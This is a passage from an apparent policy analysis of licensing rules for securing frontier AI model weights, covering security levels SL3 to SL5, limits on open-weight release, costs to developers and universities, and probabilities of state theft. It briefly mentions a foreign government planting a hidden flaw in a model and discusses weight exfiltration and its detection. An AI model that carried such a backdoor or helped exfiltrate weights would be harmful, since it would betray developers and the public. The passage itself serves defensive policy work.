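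Supporters of protection have to assume that someone would steal the weights and use the head start, and there is little public evidence for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. LLaMA's weights did leak, but the people who leaked them got the file from Meta. However, a competent spy would leave no public evidence, and developers rarely have to report a theft.

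The gap also depends partly on security. If open-weight developers keep up by distilling closed models or stealing techniques, better security would widen the gap and make the closed weights more worth protecting.

### Whether a license should restrict open release

The US government currently focuses more on closed models than on open ones. Its unpublished review framework explicitly leaves out open-weight models, according to the trade publication Forkast. Mozilla reports that over the summer Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it.

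A license that exempted developers who plan to publish their weights would create a loophole. A company could avoid the cost of SL3 by announcing an open release, then keep the model on a badly guarded server while it decided whether publishing was safe. In August, Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls because it was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A thief who took the file in those two weeks could have released it without the strengthened controls.

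The duty to protect weights should therefore apply until release, whatever the developer plans to do afterwards. This would close the loophole at a modest cost to open developers, who would need the protection for only a few months. But a company could still protect a dangerous model at SL4 until the day before it publishes the weights online.

Preventing that requires a limit on what developers may publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks of each case. The main argument for a limit is that nobody can reverse a release. But a limit would also take away some benefits of open models. AISI points out that users can run these models privately, that no provider can change or withdraw them, and that some safety research needs access to the weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues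 that holding open models back would leave users and businesses dependent on a few firms.

A reasonable compromise would be to let a developer publish a model's weights unless tests show that the model is clearly more dangerous than the best one already available to download. The agency would have to include foreign models in that comparison. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, 84 days further back than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a license had blocked Ergo, anyone who wanted a more capable model could have downloaded Kimi.

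The weakness of this compromise is that every foreign release would raise the level of capability that American developers may publish. An American license can't stop Moonshot or Zhipu from releasing models, so the government can slow them only indirectly. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic favors tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weight security belongs with these measures, since a foreign company that stole an American model could alter it and publish it as its own.

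### Money, staff and research speed

There are few public figures for the cost of weight security, and there seems to be no good estimate of what it would cost a developer to go from SL3 to SL4. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions of dollars, but that presumably covers whole data centers, including chips that developers would have bought anyway, so the extra cost of the security could be much smaller.

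Some of the costs can be roughly estimated. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing slowed training by 10 to 13%. At that rate, a run that would normally use $1 billion of computing would need about $110 million to $150 million more, though their result may not hold at that size.

Staffing looks cheaper. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two people with the highest level of vetting in the secure zones at all times, and an escort for anyone with less vetting. Keeping two people there around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten employees per zone. At $400,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, a small expense for a frontier developer. Recruiting them may be harder than paying them, because they must be qualified and willing to work in a windowless room without a phone.

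The biggest drawback of the protection is probably slower research. The SL5 draft's limits on transfers between buildings might force a developer to stop spreading one training run over several sites. The draft acknowledges that such training may prove infeasible and mentions one speculative alternative, in which the sites train separately and exchange updates by physical delivery once a day. Otherwise the developer would need one site large enough for the whole run.

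The cost of isolating a model depends on what the model is for. If a developer is close to automating AI research, its best model may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Isolation would then cost the developer fewer sales, but each week of lost research would do it more harm.

Nevo's answer is to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them, since having the option doesn't in itself slow anyone down. This seems right about research speed, but the country would still be paying for buildings and hardware it may never need, as it does with vaccine stockpiles.

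Developers' current security spending is a poor guide to what protection is worth, because much of the harm from weak security falls on other people. In Nevo's example, a foreign government plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a war, and the developer's profits don't suffer until the war starts.

### Small firms and universities

Much of the cost of security is fixed. Small and large developers both need someone to monitor alarms at night, for example. If SL3 cost $50 million a year regardless of company size, it would take 0.5% of the budget of a developer spending $10 billion a year, but 10% for one spending $500 million. Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing, which a rich developer can absorb more easily than a small open-source team.

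A compute threshold can exempt most small organizations. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take one NVIDIA H100 chip about 70 million hours if it ran at 40% of its top speed. At $2 an hour, that is $140 million. Newer chips do the work for less, but very few universities or young companies could pay even half as much. The license would mostly affect well-funded start-ups making their first attempt at a frontier model.

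The FRONTIER Act also uses company size. Size is a sensible criterion for paperwork and audits but a poor one for guarding weights, because a model is no less worth stealing when its developer has few employees. A small company with a dangerous model needs help meeting the standard more than it needs an exemption.

Shared secure facilities could provide that help. A start-up could rent space at one of Nevo's proposed pilot sites or from a cloud company that had passed inspection. Sharing spreads the fixed costs, but it lets a thief reach several developers' models by breaking into one place. Several of the largest cloud companies build their own models, so a start-up might have to store its weights with a competitor. A government site avoids that problem but gives officials power over who gets in, so they should have to allocate space by published criteria.

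A license would affect universities mainly as users of models. If it banned the release of strong open-weight models, academics who study how models work internally would lose some of their best material. They could do some of this work as visitors at a shared facility, though a graduate student can't easily run months of experiments that way.

### Whether anyone can keep a file from a state

Some security engineers think the effort is misplaced, because nobody can protect a file in daily use from a state that makes stealing it a top priority. They argue that intelligence services have methods that no published list covers. They also expect companies to reject real isolation as too disruptive, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. They have good reason to, given the record of defense contractors' self-assessments.

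Many specialists share at least part of this pessimism. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The polls showed a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and broad agreement that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most, but they also know more about the problem.

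Even if the skeptics are right about SL5, weaker protection can still be useful. Criminal groups and industrial spies around the world could steal a model guarded at SL2. Stealing one guarded at SL4 would probably require one of the few operations that a leading state treats as a top priority, and a state that used such an operation on an AI developer could not also use it on a missile program or a foreign ministry.

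Protection also delays theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* aims to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Under Dean's definition, a developer meets a security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the type of attacker that level covers from stealing the weights within two months. This is a better test for a license than whether a state could ever succeed, because the weights lose much of their value once anyone can download a similar model.

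Suppose a state has a 5% chance each month of stealing a developer's best model. Over two years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. But if open-weight models catch up with each model after six months, the chance of losing any particular model while it still matters is only 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. The state would probably steal at least one model over the two years, and would have it a few months before an open-weight equivalent appeared. If nobody noticed the break-in, it could take each new model as well, so detecting an intruder quickly is nearly as valuable as keeping one out.

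The narrow gap between open and closed models makes closed weights less valuable to steal and easier to protect, because the defenses have to hold for only a few months. If the gap widened to several years, the weights would be far more valuable and the skeptics' argument would be much stronger. That argument is already strong for a model that a hostile state must never have. The safest way to protect such a model is not to train it, or to delete it if it already exists.
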